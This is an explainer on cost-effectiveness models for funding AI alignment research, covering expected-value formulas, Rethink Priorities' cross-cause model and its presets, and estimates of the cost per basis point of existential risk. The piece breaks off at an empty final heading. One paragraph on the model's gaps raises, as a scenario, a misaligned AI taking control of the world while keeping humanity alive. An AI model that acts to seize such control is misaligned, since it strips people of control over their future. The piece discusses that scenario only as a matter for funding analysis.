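# Quantitative cost-effectiveness models of AI alignment research

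## What goes into a cost-effectiveness estimate for alignment research?

A cost-effectiveness model of AI alignment research estimates how much a given amount of spending on that research lowers the probability of a catastrophe from AI, and what that reduction is worth. Alignment research aims to get AI systems to do what the people responsible for them intend. *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the aim as advanced systems that behave as intended even when no human is supervising them. The catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's future value, and the probability of such an event is called existential risk.

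Funders want a cost-effectiveness estimate because they have little else by which to judge alignment research. A charity that hands out bed nets can count nets and, with some effort, deaths from malaria, but an alignment project tries to prevent something that will happen once or never. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research, and explained the grant at unusual length because it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess. A model breaks one unanswerable question into several smaller ones and lets donors compare alignment research with other uses of the same money, though the research remains hard to assess.

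### The formula, one factor at a time

In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on choosing between charitable causes, Clatterbuck (2024) breaks the estimate into the change in the probability of catastrophe, the payoff from avoiding it, and the cost. The method is based on expected value, which is the sum of the payoffs of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

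The change in probability depends first on P(any effect), the chance that the project affects the risk at all. A project may have no effect because the research team reaches a dead end, solves a problem that later AI systems turn out not to have, or publishes a good result that no developer uses.

A project can backfire by raising the risk it was meant to lower, for instance if its technique makes AI systems easier to sell and so speeds up their development. The model therefore includes the probability that a project's effect, if it has one, is good (P(good | effect)) and the probability that it is bad (P(bad | effect)), which add up to one.

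Each kind of effect also has a size. The usual unit is the basis point, one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.01%. A fall in existential risk from 10% to 9.9% is a fall of ten basis points. Putting the pieces together:

*expected risk reduction = P(any effect) × [P(good | effect) × size of good effect − P(bad | effect) × size of bad effect]*

Dividing by the cost gives risk reduction per dollar, and multiplying by the value of avoiding the catastrophe turns that into good done per dollar:

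*value per dollar = expected risk reduction × value of avoiding the catastrophe ÷ cost*

P(any effect), the cost and the value of avoiding the catastrophe only scale the answer, so a tenfold error in one of them produces a tenfold error in the result. The bracket contains a subtraction, so even a modest error there can change the sign of the result and make a good project look harmful.

The "size" of a risk reduction can be absolute or relative. An absolute reduction is measured in basis points, while a relative reduction is the share of the existing risk that is removed. Cutting a 10% risk to 9% is an absolute reduction of one percentage point and a relative reduction of 10%. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, uses relative reductions in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model (CCM). Converting a relative reduction to an absolute one requires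 multiplying it by the baseline risk, so the modeller also has to guess the baseline, and people disagree about the baseline risk from AI by more than a factor of ten. A reduction of 20 basis points removes a fiftieth of the risk if the baseline is 10%, and a fifth if it is 1%.

### A worked example

A hypothetical alignment programme costs $1 billion and has a 5% chance of affecting existential risk. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points and a 30% chance that it raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

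| Outcome | Probability | Change in risk (basis points) | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers the risk | 3.5% | −20 | −0.70 |
| Raises the risk | 1.5% | +10 | +0.15 |
| Sum | 100% | | −0.55 |

The expected reduction is 0.55 basis points, which puts the price of one basis point at about $1.8 billion.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people, and we count nobody else, then reducing its probability by 0.55 basis points (0.000055) saves 440,000 expected lives. At $1 billion, the programme costs about $2,300 per expected life saved. Also counting people who could live later makes the cost per life far lower, even with the same evidence about the research.

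Many models measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, instead of lives saved. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. This lets researchers compare a programme that prevents deaths with one that prevents blindness or pain. If each life saved in the example stands for 40 healthy years (another invented figure), the programme averts 17.6 million DALYs in expectation, or 17.6 for every $1,000. The CCM also gives its results in DALYs averted per $1,000.

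"Expected lives saved" is an average over all possible outcomes, and in 95 cases out of 100 the programme does nothing. Even where it lowers the risk by 20 basis points, it changes the outcome only in the rare case where it prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The billion dollars has about a 1 in 14,000 chance of averting the end of humanity and about a 1 in 67,000 chance of causing it. A donor who pays $2,300 per expected life is buying a very small chance of an enormous benefit, which differs from buying bed nets even when the expected number of lives saved per dollar is the same.

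### The next dollar

The example treats the programme in isolation. Donors usually give to a field that already exists, so the relevant figure is marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does, rather than the average over all dollars so far. The marginal figure is usually lower than the average because researchers tend to take the most promising problems first.

It is easy to confuse a researcher's average impact with the marginal impact of adding one. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a forum post, gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where their work plausibly mattered, and divided this by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that the result was an average, and argued that a field of 500 people has much more than half the chance of success that a field of 1,000 has. For illustration, suppose 1,000 researchers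 have a 10% chance of success and the first 500 alone have a 7% chance. The average researcher then adds 0.01 percentage points, but each of the second 500 adds only 0.006.

A related correction accounts for counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with the money and what would have happened without it. If the hypothetical programme had a 40% chance of finding another backer anyway, the donor could claim only 60% of the 0.55 basis points, and the cost per basis point would rise from $1.8 billion to about $3 billion. This slightly understates the donor's impact, since the other backer could spend its billion on something else, possibly something nearly as good.

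Costs also depend on what the modeller includes. Some models start from the effect of one additional researcher, and *Quant model for AI safety donations*, a forum exchange, explains how to convert that into an effect per dollar. A researcher who lowers existential risk by one in a million and costs $1 million lowers it by one in a trillion per dollar, or ten basis points per billion dollars. The cost has to include offices and administration as well as salary. According to the same exchange, MIRI's budget estimate for 2019 allocated only about half of its spending to research personnel.

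### From single guesses to distributions

A modeller can't know that the chance of the research having any effect is exactly 5%. They may think it lies between 0.5% and 20%, and may be as unsure about the other inputs. Monte Carlo simulation is the standard way to carry this uncertainty through to the result. The modeller gives each input a probability distribution, and a computer draws a random value for each one and calculates the result, many thousands of times. This produces a distribution of results instead of a single figure.

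The CCM draws 150,000 samples for each input. In each run, it also randomly determines whether the project works, fails or backfires. A simpler model would instead scale down every result to account for the probability of failure. Both methods give the same average, but the random draw also shows how often the money achieves nothing, which matters to a donor who dislikes that prospect.

Using ranges instead of single values also changes the average, usually upwards. If the good effect in the invented programme might be 2, 20 or 200 basis points, with equal odds, the middle value is still 20, but the mean is 74, and the expected reduction rises from 0.55 basis points to about 2.4. The programme now looks more than four times as good, only because the modeller is less certain about the size of the effect. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in the CCM. Even for fairly ordinary projects,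 rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value.

### Models before 2020

Attempts to quantify the value of alignment research go back to at least 2015. The Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford, proposed a model of the cost-effectiveness of additional resources for AI safety, with diminishing returns and uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, funded the work. In August 2015 the Global Priorities Project also put a simple calculator online for people considering joining the field. Users entered their estimates of the total existential risk from advanced AI, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the safety effort would avert, and the size of the research community by the time dangerous systems arrive.

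*How much does work in AI safety help the world* presented a later version that took probability distributions as inputs. Its core calculation multiplied the total risk by the share averted by a doubling, then divided the result by twice the eventual size of the community. With a 10% risk, a 10% share and 1,000 researchers (invented inputs again), each researcher reduces the risk by 0.05 basis points.

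A commenter got a suspiciously high chance of averting catastrophe from this version and traced it to two inputs that the model drew independently: the eventual size of the community, and how much one recruit today would enlarge it. Both depend on how long advanced AI takes to arrive, because a longer wait gives the field more time to grow and an early recruit more time to draw in others. Independent draws can pair a small field with a recruit who has drawn in many people, which is very unlikely in reality. The commenter's solution was to replace both inputs with a single estimate of the fraction by which one more person enlarges the field.

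Michael Dickens, a donor deciding where to give his own money, built a broader spreadsheet in about 2016 that compared alignment research with animal advocacy and with cash transfers to poor households. He started with a prior, a distribution for how good charitable projects generally are, and combined it with each estimate. On a logarithmic scale, this amounts to a weighted average of the prior and the estimate, in which vaguer estimates get less weight.

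Adjusting estimates toward a prior can reverse their ranking. Suppose the prior has a median of 1 and a spread of half an order of magnitude, as in Dickens's sensitivity tests. An invented estimate of 10,000 with the same spread falls to a median of 100, while an invented estimate of 1,000,000 with a spread of 1.7 orders of magnitude falls to about 3. Dickens gave that 1.7 spread, a factor of about 50 in either direction, to the amount of work needed to prevent a hostile or indifferent AI. In his results, the raw estimate for alignment research was about a hundred times the one for animal advocacy, but after the adjustment it was roughly half as large. To put alignment research ahead by changing only the 1.7 spread, he had to cut it to about 1. His main assumption about alignment research was that the amount needed is very uncertain, and this affected its rank more than the size of the stakes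 did.

The Oxford Prioritisation Project faced the same problem between January and May 2017, when a group of volunteers set out to give away £10,000 as effectively as they could. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Lagerros and Sittler call the four quantitative models the team built in its last weeks "extremely speculative". The model for MIRI estimated the cost of alignment research per researcher, at about $1.8 million for a career at MIRI, with a range from $1 million to $3 million.

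The money went to 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In a comment on the project's announcement, *Four quantitative models, aggregation, and final decision*, one reader suggested that MIRI did not come first because the team had a strong prior against any organisation doing that much good, and the estimate for MIRI was too uncertain to shift that prior. The reader found this hard to accept, arguing that someone who has just learned how much may depend on humanity's survival should be more willing to believe that some projects do extraordinary good. In the reader's view, the team's prior had cancelled this argument almost entirely.

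The objection is reasonable when applied to a narrow prior. Even if a spread of half an order of magnitude describes ordinary charities, it doesn't obviously describe projects that might decide whether humanity survives. A wider prior would discount the large estimate less, but it would also discount every other large, poorly supported estimate less, which Dickens wanted to prevent. Neither model had data on alignment research that could settle how wide the prior should be.

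## How does Rethink Priorities' 2023 model value an alignment project?

Rethink Priorities released the CCM in November 2023 as a browser tool for comparing projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. A user picks a preset (a project with its inputs already filled in), changes any inputs that seem wrong, and gets a distribution of results. For an alignment project, the inputs are mostly the factors of the formula above. The tool simulates one possible future in each run rather than simply multiplying these factors together.

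### One simulated future

Each run starts by drawing a value for every input, including the cost, the size of the effect if the project succeeds, and the yearly probability of extinction in each of several "risk eras", which are periods with a constant yearly risk. The model draws each input independently of the others. Users who believe in a time of perils, in which existential risk is unusually high now and will fall to a low level if humanity survives the period, can enter a high risk for the first era and low risks for the later ones.

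The model then randomly draws whether the project succeeds. Most of the time, the project has no effect and the run scores zero. If it succeeds, it cuts the yearly risk by some proportion, but only for a few decades. Rethink Priorities assumed that no project changes the risk permanently, and that such work is valuable mainly because it helps humanity get through the next few decades.

The model then determines whether a catastrophe happens, either extinction or a smaller disaster that kills a great many people. The run counts only if the project changed whether one happened. A project that lowers the risk can therefore still score zero in a given run, because there would have been no catastrophe without it or because one happened despite it.

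In such a run, the tool compares the years of human life lived with and without the project. By default, it counts years until 3023 and limits the population to Earth's capacity. Users can choose any later cut-off, which adds inputs for how fast people spread through space, how close together habitable star systems are, and how many people live in each. If the project backfires and causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the tool counts the lost years as negative.

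Finally, the tool divides the life-years from each run by the project's cost and averages the results over all 150,000 runs. Suppose a $10 billion project prevents an extinction, and the population then stays at 10 billion until 3023 (both figures are invented). That run scores about 10 trillion life-years, or 1 million per $1,000. Averaging dollars per DALY, the more familiar measure, would not work because the cost per DALY is infinite in any run where the project has no effect.

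The model assumes that a project's effects fade after a few decades, which excludes the lasting reduction in risk that many people want from alignment research. One commenter on the model's announcement pointed out that a project might help to build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which could then keep risk low for good. As a workaround, Derek Shiller, who wrote the announcement for Rethink Priorities and helped to write the code, suggested that a user who expects such an AI within a century could set the risk very low after that and treat the project as a small boost to its eventual discovery. Shiller also accepted that the tool can't represent work that lowers risk now and raises it later, as a pause in AI development might.

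The tool's text uses "existential risk" and "extinction" almost interchangeably, but the tool counts only extinction as a permanent loss. Shiller confirmed that the team had not modelled any outcomes that are as bad as extinction but leave people alive. If a misaligned AI took control of the world and kept humanity alive, the CCM would count no permanent loss. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the same discussion that most existential risk is of this kind, and that what matters is who ends up controlling the resources of the future. If he is right, the CCM's alignment results cover only a fraction of the harm that alignment research aims to prevent.

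### The two alignment presets

The CCM has two presets for alignment work. The "AI Misalignment Megaproject" costs roughly $8 billion to $20 billion. The "Small-scale AI Misalignment Project" is something an ordinary grant might fund. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026), a student's estimate of what one more researcher achieves, listed the small project's default odds, which are close to the megaproject's.

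| | Megaproject | Small-scale project |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Lowers the risk | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Raises the risk | 0.8% | 1.1% |

In both presets, an effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and a backfire is 30% as large as a success would have been. When the small project succeeds, it lowers absolute risk by 0.000001 to 0.000055, or 0.01 to 0.55 basis points. In another of the tool's presets, a success lowers absolute risk by 0.001 to 0.05, or 10 to 500 basis points.

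For a success worth 0.2 basis points, which is inside the small project's range, the formula gives an expected risk reduction of 0.036 × (0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.06), or about 0.0044 basis points. That is roughly a 1 in 2.3 million chance of saving humanity, after subtracting the chance of destroying it. The backfire term reduces the expected benefit by only about 13%, because the preset makes backfires rarer and much smaller than successes. If backfires were as large as successes, the term would reduce the benefit by 43%.

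In the table, a project costing billions is slightly less likely to have any effect than a small one, and no more likely to backfire if it has one. One reader noticed this soon after the release and said they expected a megaproject to be more likely both to succeed and to backfire. A member of the team agreed with the reasoning and said they would probably update some of these presets.

Vasco Grilo, a forum user, doubted that a project could have exactly zero effect, since billions of dollars of research would surely change the risk at least slightly. Grilo proposed giving every project some effect and shrinking the effects to keep the expected value the same. Shiller replied that zero in the CCM means that no disaster was averted, even if the probability changed.

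### What the presets produce

Grilo ran the presets with their default inputs and posted the averages in the comments on Rethink Priorities' announcement. The existential-risk figures changed with each run, and Grilo offered them only as order-of-magnitude estimates. The table shows some of these averages. "GiveWell's bar" is the level of cost-effectiveness that the charity evaluator GiveWell looks for in the programmes it funds.

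| Preset | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI misuse, small project | 269,000 |
| Nuclear safety, small project | 48,000 |
| Nanotechnology safety, small project | 16,000 |
| Biorisk, small project | 8,915 |
| AI misalignment, small project | 1,718 |
| AI misalignment, megaproject | 1,611 |
| Preventing natural disasters, small project | 1,558 |
| Cage-free chicken campaign | 714 |
| GiveWell's bar | 21 |
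| Direct cash transfers | 2 |

On these figures, alignment research does about 80 times as much good per dollar as a programme at GiveWell's bar and a little over twice as much as a campaign to get hens out of cages. Fairly large errors in the inputs wouldn't reverse the first comparison, but they could reverse the second, which also depends on the model's thousand-year cut-off. If the benefit of the alignment presets were spread evenly over the thousand years, counting only the first 430 or so would make them about as cost-effective as the cage-free campaign, and counting only the first 180 would reduce their benefit to about 300 DALYs averted per $1,000. Laura Duffy, another member of the team, compared existential-risk work with other causes over only the next 120 to 180 years. Clatterbuck reports that cage-free campaigns did at least as well in every scenario Duffy thought plausible.

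Nobody on the team had a strong argument for choosing a thousand years. One commenter called it extremely short for a donor who cares about the whole future of humanity, and several times too long for one who cares about people alive now and their near descendants. A team member replied that the group had been divided and had compromised. The figure suits neither kind of donor very well, but either can change it.

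The outputs can also be roughly converted into basis points of extinction risk. If 10 billion people are alive until 3023, removing one basis point is worth about a billion life-years. At 1,611 DALYs per $1,000, the megaproject averts about 1.6 billion DALYs per billion dollars, which is equivalent to lowering extinction risk by about 1.6 basis points. This conversion ignores the smaller disasters that the CCM also counts and the chance that humanity is saved once but dies out later anyway. According to Clatterbuck, surveys of researchers in the field typically find estimates between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars for an effective project, a range that includes this figure.

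The ranking within existential risk is much harder to take seriously. Grilo was struck that preventing natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as both alignment projects, although the chance of a natural disaster killing everyone is tiny. Shiller's explanation was that much of that preset's value, at least over the next thousand years, comes from preventing smaller disasters, and he saw nothing obviously wrong with the result. He may well be right, but then the figure for natural disasters mostly measures lives saved in ordinary catastrophes, and the comparison is little help in judging which project does more to prevent extinction. The AI misuse project also comes out more than 150 times as cost-effective as the small misalignment project.

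Even the model's benchmarks are rough. Grilo noticed that the CCM valued cash transfers at 2 DALYs per $1,000, well above the 1.2 the team had itself calculated from GiveWell's estimates. Shiller said to treat such values as accurate to about an order of magnitude. The error in the alignment estimates is probably far larger, because researchers have studied cash transfers in many trials but nobody has ever measured an alignment project's effect on extinction risk.

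### Why the average changes sign

When Rethink Priorities extended the model's time horizon beyond 3023, the average over 150,000 runs varied between large positive and large negative values. Two people who entered identical inputs could therefore get opposite answers.

Dan Keys, another commenter, explained that a project of this kind might have roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting extinction. A batch of 150,000 runs will then usually contain one or two in which the project matters, though sometimes three or none. The other runs contribute zero, so the average depends entirely on those few, and it is negative if the project backfired in them.

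With 1.5 relevant runs expected per batch, the chance of getting none is about 22%. Suppose a quarter of the relevant runs are backfires, and the stakes vary so much that the run with the largest stakes decides the sign of the total. Then about 58% of batches would have a positive average, 19% would have a negative one, and the rest would show no effect on extinction, even though the project and the donor's beliefs are the same in every batch.

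The stakes vary that much because the CCM assumes that people spread outwards at a constant speed in every direction, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of the distance covered. A tenfold increase in speed makes the volume a thousand times as large. A single run with a fast expansion and a long-lived civilisation can therefore outweigh every other run in the batch. Shiller described the result in similar terms, saying that if work on a risk backfires in a quarter of cases, perhaps a quarter of batches will have a negative mean.

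The simulation can also miss rare events entirely. One user tested the small-scale biorisk preset with an expansion speed of nine-tenths the speed of light, a future of 100 million years and a yearly extinction risk of one in 100 million in the last era. These settings should have produced an astronomical result, but the tool never showed more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000. Shiller attributed this to the batches containing smaller catastrophes but no extinctions, which left the value of the vast future out of the calculation. When he raised the probability of extinction, the results became very large.

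The same problem can affect the small alignment project. If a success lowers extinction risk by 0.2 basis points, the project averts extinction in about one run in 2 million. A plain simulation of 150,000 runs would usually contain no such run.

More runs make the model's average more reliable. If every relevant run had equal stakes and a quarter of them backfired, the typical error in the average of 150,000 runs would be about 1.6 times the average. With 1.5 billion runs, it would be under 2%. Real stakes are very unequal, so reaching that accuracy would take even more runs. Rethink Priorities reported that the average stabilized after billions of runs and that, with inputs the team found plausible, existential-risk projects then had a higher long-term expected value than the others. It concluded that the expected value is knowable, but that nobody can say much about what any single project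 will achieve. The team planned an update that would let users request billions of samples.

A better method might avoid most of the problem. Keys suggested calculating the chance that a project averts or causes an extinction exactly, using all 150,000 draws to estimate the value of the future, and then multiplying the two. Every draw would then carry some information. Another reader asked why the team needed simulation at all, since the result looked like a product of a few random variables. Shiller answered that simulation keeps working as a model grows more complicated, and that the risk eras and the two kinds of catastrophe would be hard to handle with exact formulas. Michael Dickens, whose earlier spreadsheet heavily discounted vague estimates, had worked on the CCM as a contractor and had also wondered why it needed simulation. After the release he wrote code for exact and numerical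 methods in his spare time, but hadn't tried running the CCM on it.

Even a perfectly computed average is only as accurate as the user's inputs, and Rethink Priorities admits to having almost no idea about the two that matter most for the long-run result, the speed of expansion and the time until extinction. Drawing the values independently adds an error that more runs can't remove. For instance, if projects are more likely to backfire in the same futures in which humanity would have spread fastest, the true expected value could be hugely negative.

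Comparisons between causes have a similar but smaller problem. The tool simulates each project separately, even when two projects depend on the same assumption, such as the level of extinction risk. One commenter pointed out that this understates the certainty that one project beats another. Two projects aimed at the same danger should do well or badly together, and separate simulations don't capture that. The ranking by simple average is mostly unaffected, but a statement such as "project A beats project B in 70% of runs" would mean little.

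### The dispute over the defaults

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thought the presets undervalued alignment research. He said the small project's range had too many zeroes, and that a 3% chance of success seemed far too low for a megaproject costing more than $8 billion. Michael St Jules asked whether the 3% was an absolute reduction in risk, which would be quite a lot. Sempere said it was the chance of success, and that with the other multipliers the megaproject would reduce risk by about 0.6% over the next century.

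Mo Putera then made two corrections to Sempere's calculation. The 3% was rounded up from 2.7%, which was the chance of any effect, and the chance of a *good* effect was only 1.9%. Sempere had also left out the possibility of the project backfiring. Putera noted that both corrections help Sempere's case because they make the preset even more pessimistic than Sempere had said.

It is harder to say whether the preset is too pessimistic, partly because Sempere didn't specify whether his 0.6% was an absolute or relative reduction in risk. An absolute reduction would be 60 basis points for $8 billion to $20 billion, or 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars. A relative reduction would be a tenth of that if the baseline risk is 10%. Both figures fall within the range from the surveys of researchers. The preset reaches them in an unusual way, because with a 3% chance of success, a success has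 to remove about a fifth of the risk (if the 0.6% is relative) or about 20 percentage points (if it is absolute). Someone could reasonably think that $8 billion has a much higher than 3% chance of having some effect, but that the effect would be much smaller, and get the same expected value.

Shiller defended the low odds by arguing that extra billions would matter only if the technical problem fell within a certain range of difficulty. It may be so hard that no amount of money would solve it in time, given how fast AI is developing, or so easy that developers would solve it anyway. Even if funding led to a solution, someone would still have to persuade companies and governments to adopt it. He also thought a billionaire with no connection to the field would find it harder to hire experts and win cooperation than an insider or the US government would.

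This is a good argument for putting the chance of any effect well below 100%. It doesn't support 2.7% in particular, and Shiller didn't claim that it did. He found it plausible that the chance of an effect should be somewhat higher, and the chance that the effect is good lower, because a few billion dollars is likely to change things one way or another.

How much that revision would change the project's value depends on the size of a backfire. Suppose the chance of any effect rises to 10% and the chance that an effect is good falls to 55% (invented figures). If backfires are 30% as large as successes, as in the preset, the project becomes about two and a half times as valuable. If they are equally large, the project is worth slightly less than the preset would be under the same assumption, even though it is almost four times as likely to have an effect.

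Zach Stein-Perlman objected that the model's default values dramatically underestimate what a technologically mature civilisation could do with the universe. He suggested that surviving the time of perils might be worth 10^70 happy human lives. Since Rethink Priorities intended to use the CCM to help assess its own research projects, he feared it would undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10^20.

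Shiller granted that the model underestimates the expected value of the far future, but said that it could represent much of what Stein-Perlman described. A user who moves the cut-off can model people spreading at close to the speed of light, with a quintillion minds around every star. The CCM can't handle populations that grow faster than the cube of time, and it gives future people the same welfare as people today, which Shiller called probably pessimistic. He doubted that any of this mattered much. Once large populations are possible, the model implies enormous returns to preventing extinction whatever the exact number, and the remaining question is how a donor feels about very small chances of very large gains.

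Stein-Perlman later withdrew part of his criticism. He didn't believe that the true ratio between the two kinds of work was anywhere near 10^20, mostly because global health and animal welfare work also affects the long-term future, and the CCM leaves those effects out. This is arguably a more serious criticism than the original one, because moving the cut-off from 3023 to a million years from now raises the value of an alignment project but doesn't change the value of a bed net. The tool's comparison between causes therefore becomes less meaningful as the horizon gets longer, and the donors who most want a long horizon would have to rely on it.

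When Grilo pointed to the natural disaster result, Shiller advised putting "very little trust in the default parameters of the projects". The team had set out to provide defaults that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but couldn't agree on them and decided to distance itself from the ones it used. Elsewhere, Shiller described the defaults as team members' best guesses and said the team hadn't always chosen them systematically.

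Another commenter objected that most users will keep the defaults, including some of the funders Rethink Priorities most wants to influence. The commenter thought the defaults were far from the views of people who had considered these questions carefully, and suggested commissioning values from researchers who could explain them. Shiller called the criticism fair and raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults, so that users could switch between the views of different camps. This would have made the disagreement visible, whereas a single preset of 2.7% looks like a finding even with many warnings around it.

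Despite the warnings about the presets, the commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* still recommended the small project's odds as a template in 2026, because the student's model had no term for research that does harm. The commenter agreed that the default values mattered less than the reminder to check whether a project is likely to help or harm.

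## What does it cost to lower existential risk by one basis point?

The CCM's default figures for its alignment megaproject imply a cost of roughly $625 million per basis point of reduction in extinction risk. Other figures range from $1 million to more than $3 trillion per basis point. They reflect disagreement about how much good safety work does, but they also measure three different things in the same unit.

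The *value* of a basis point is the most a funder would pay for one if nothing cheaper were available. It depends on how many lives are at stake and what a life is worth, not on whether alignment research works. The *project cost* is the estimated cost per basis point removed by a particular piece of work. The *last-dollar price* is what a basis point costs at the end of a large budget, after the funder has paid for all the better options. Funders can use it as a threshold and turn down any project that costs more per basis point.

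In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere (2026) suspects that people have overvalued work on the long-term future by confusing what something is worth with what it costs. He once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him in productivity and mental health, but he has no reason to pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500.

### The question of 2021

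In November 2021, Linch, a forum user who worked at Rethink Priorities, asked how much the effective altruism movement should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, or one basis point. An answer would let researchers drop whole topics. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids at about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. If a basis point is worth $100 million, eliminating the asteroid risk is worth only $1 million, and any realistic project is likely to cost more than that.

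Linch was comfortable paying about $100 million per basis point, as long as further scrutiny was unlikely to change the estimate much, and up to about $300 million if the project was urgent. At $1 billion, Linch leaned against funding a project but still wanted research and seed money for it, since richer donors might arrive later. Linch opposed funding projects that cost well above $10 billion per basis point.

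Linch based the $100 million figure on one unnamed project. Opinion on whether to fund it had moved from no to yes within a few years, without much new evidence about the project itself, and Linch worked backwards from that change. Linch then adjusted for liking the project more than other people did and for the money the movement might have in future. This is weak support for the figure, which several other people went on to use.

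A friend of Linch's got slightly lower numbers by dividing the movement's money by the remaining existential risk, then adjusting for the next project being less cost-effective than the average one. Other people in the discussion estimated the money at about $50 billion, and Ord puts existential risk this century at one in six, or about 1,670 basis points. That gives an average cost of about $30 million per basis point. If the next project is a third as cost-effective as the average (an invented figure), it would cost about $90 million per basis point.

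Another respondent guessed that existential risk over the next hundred years would rise from 10% to 17% if the movement lost all $50 billion of its money, and to 10.13% if it lost $2 billion. On these guesses, the last $2 billion lowers risk by 13 basis points at $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion lowers it by 700 basis points at an average of about $71 million each. The respondent made up every risk level, but the method separates the marginal cost of a basis point from the average cost.

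The wording of the question also mattered. One person first thought that $50 million of well-directed funding could lower existential risk by one basis point. They then asked themselves whether they would take $50 million away from existing safety work in exchange for that reduction. They would not, so they halved their answer to $25 million.

Another respondent started from the opinion of Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund are 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as good global health grants. The fund makes grants to reduce existential risk, many of them for AI safety. With 8 billion people alive, lowering extinction risk by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Saving that many through global health grants, at $4,250 per life, would cost $3.4 billion, so the fund would need $34 million to $340 million. The respondent warned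 that this was the wrong way to find the cost, because it assumes the cost-effectiveness it is supposed to establish.

Two answers estimated the value of a basis point rather than its cost. Khorton, another forum user, multiplied 700,000 expected lives (for a population of 7 billion) by $5,000, roughly what it costs to save a life through the best global health charities, and got $3.5 billion. Sempere added future people. He assumed a constant population and valued each year at 5% less than the one before, which makes the whole future worth 20 times the present year and raises the estimate to $70 billion. With a discount rate of 0.01% and slightly higher values for the other inputs, he got $100 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year. Sempere soon conceded that such figures are upper bounds that don't constrain funders, who can probably buy the same reduction for much less.

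### The .01% Fund

Linch's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposed a grantmaking fund based on the $100 million figure. The fund would ask for projects that could lower existential risk by more than one basis point for $100 million to $1 billion each, counting the value of people's time as well as money. It would make seed grants of $30,000 to $10 million and leave larger funders to take over the projects that did well. Linch hoped a numerical target would make applicants more ambitious and give grantmakers practice in judging quantitative claims.

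Applicants would estimate the reduction on the assumption that everything went well. If a project has a one in ten chance of going well and costs the same either way, its cost per expected basis point is ten times what the applicant's estimate implies. Starting with small amounts of funding reduces the problem, because projects that failed early would never receive the larger sums.

A fund that selects for high estimates will also select for mistaken ones. Linch admitted the fund might back projects whose estimates added up to saving ten Earths, but thought grantmakers would learn to judge the models. Linch also thought people make the same mistake when they argue in words, where it is harder to see. One commenter mentioned ALLFED, a charity that prepares for global food shortages and had made its own cost-effectiveness estimates. Some funders liked it less because the estimates seemed too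 favourable.

Another reader asked how many basis points existing projects had removed. Linch had no model for any of them, and said that people in AI mostly could not tell whether they were raising or lowering the risk. The fund would therefore have focused on other areas, such as protection against pandemics. By September 2022 Linch had no real plans to start it, and called the $100 million to $1 billion range off-the-cuff and not at all robust. Linch thought there were more reasons to raise the figures than to lower them, and worried about other people building on them.

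### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

The best-known figure from a large funder is $20 billion per basis point. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, explained the estimate behind it in a January 2021 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a foundation gives away does the least good. A foundation that knew how much good that dollar would do could each year fund every grant that would do more good per dollar, and save the rest of its money.

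Cotra's team wanted a project that could absorb an enormous budget without its returns falling much. Global health donors already have one in GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. For existential risk, the team chose work to speed up the response to new pathogens, because biotechnology is expensive and already employs many people who could do the work. The money would pay for stockpiles, vaccines against whole families of viruses, and tools for detecting and sequencing a virus on site. Cotra thought this could allow a vaccine or antiviral rollout to start a few weeks after a new virus appears, instead of several months to a year.

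The model assumes that humanity will eventually develop this ability anyway, so the money only brings it forward. Suppose pathogens pose one basis point of existential risk a year and a mature response system removes half of it (both figures are invented). Having the system in 2040 instead of 2041 then avoids half a basis point of risk, which would cost $10 billion at Open Philanthropy's price.

Open Philanthropy estimated a cost of about $200 trillion per world saved. Saving a world means lowering existential risk by 10,000 basis points, so one basis point costs about $20 billion. Cotra called this quite good "in some sort of cosmic sense", since $200 trillion is less than two years of world output. It looks much worse to a philanthropist with $50 billion, who could buy only two and a half basis points.

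In the 2021 discussion, one commenter said that $20 billion per basis point was still far better than the charities GiveWell recommends. Linch checked this by multiplying $20 billion by 10,000 and dividing by 8 billion people, which gives $25,000 per life saved, about five times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. The commenter then limited the claim to people who also care about the long-term future. If only people alive today count, lowering the risk would have to cost $4 billion per basis point to match a charity that saves a life for $5,000.

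The $20 billion estimate is for pathogen work, not alignment research. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it was meant to be conservative, that Open Philanthropy thought AI work was more cost-effective, and that the purpose was to find out whether the foundation could spend much more on the long-term future at a reasonable return. She had begun a second estimate focused on AI, with about ten projects that could each absorb a tenth of the money. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held the same month, Cotra (2021) said she was working on how much existential risk the last dollar would remove. More than five years later, Sempere's review still lists only the pathogen figure for Open Philanthropy.

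### How a guess became a benchmark

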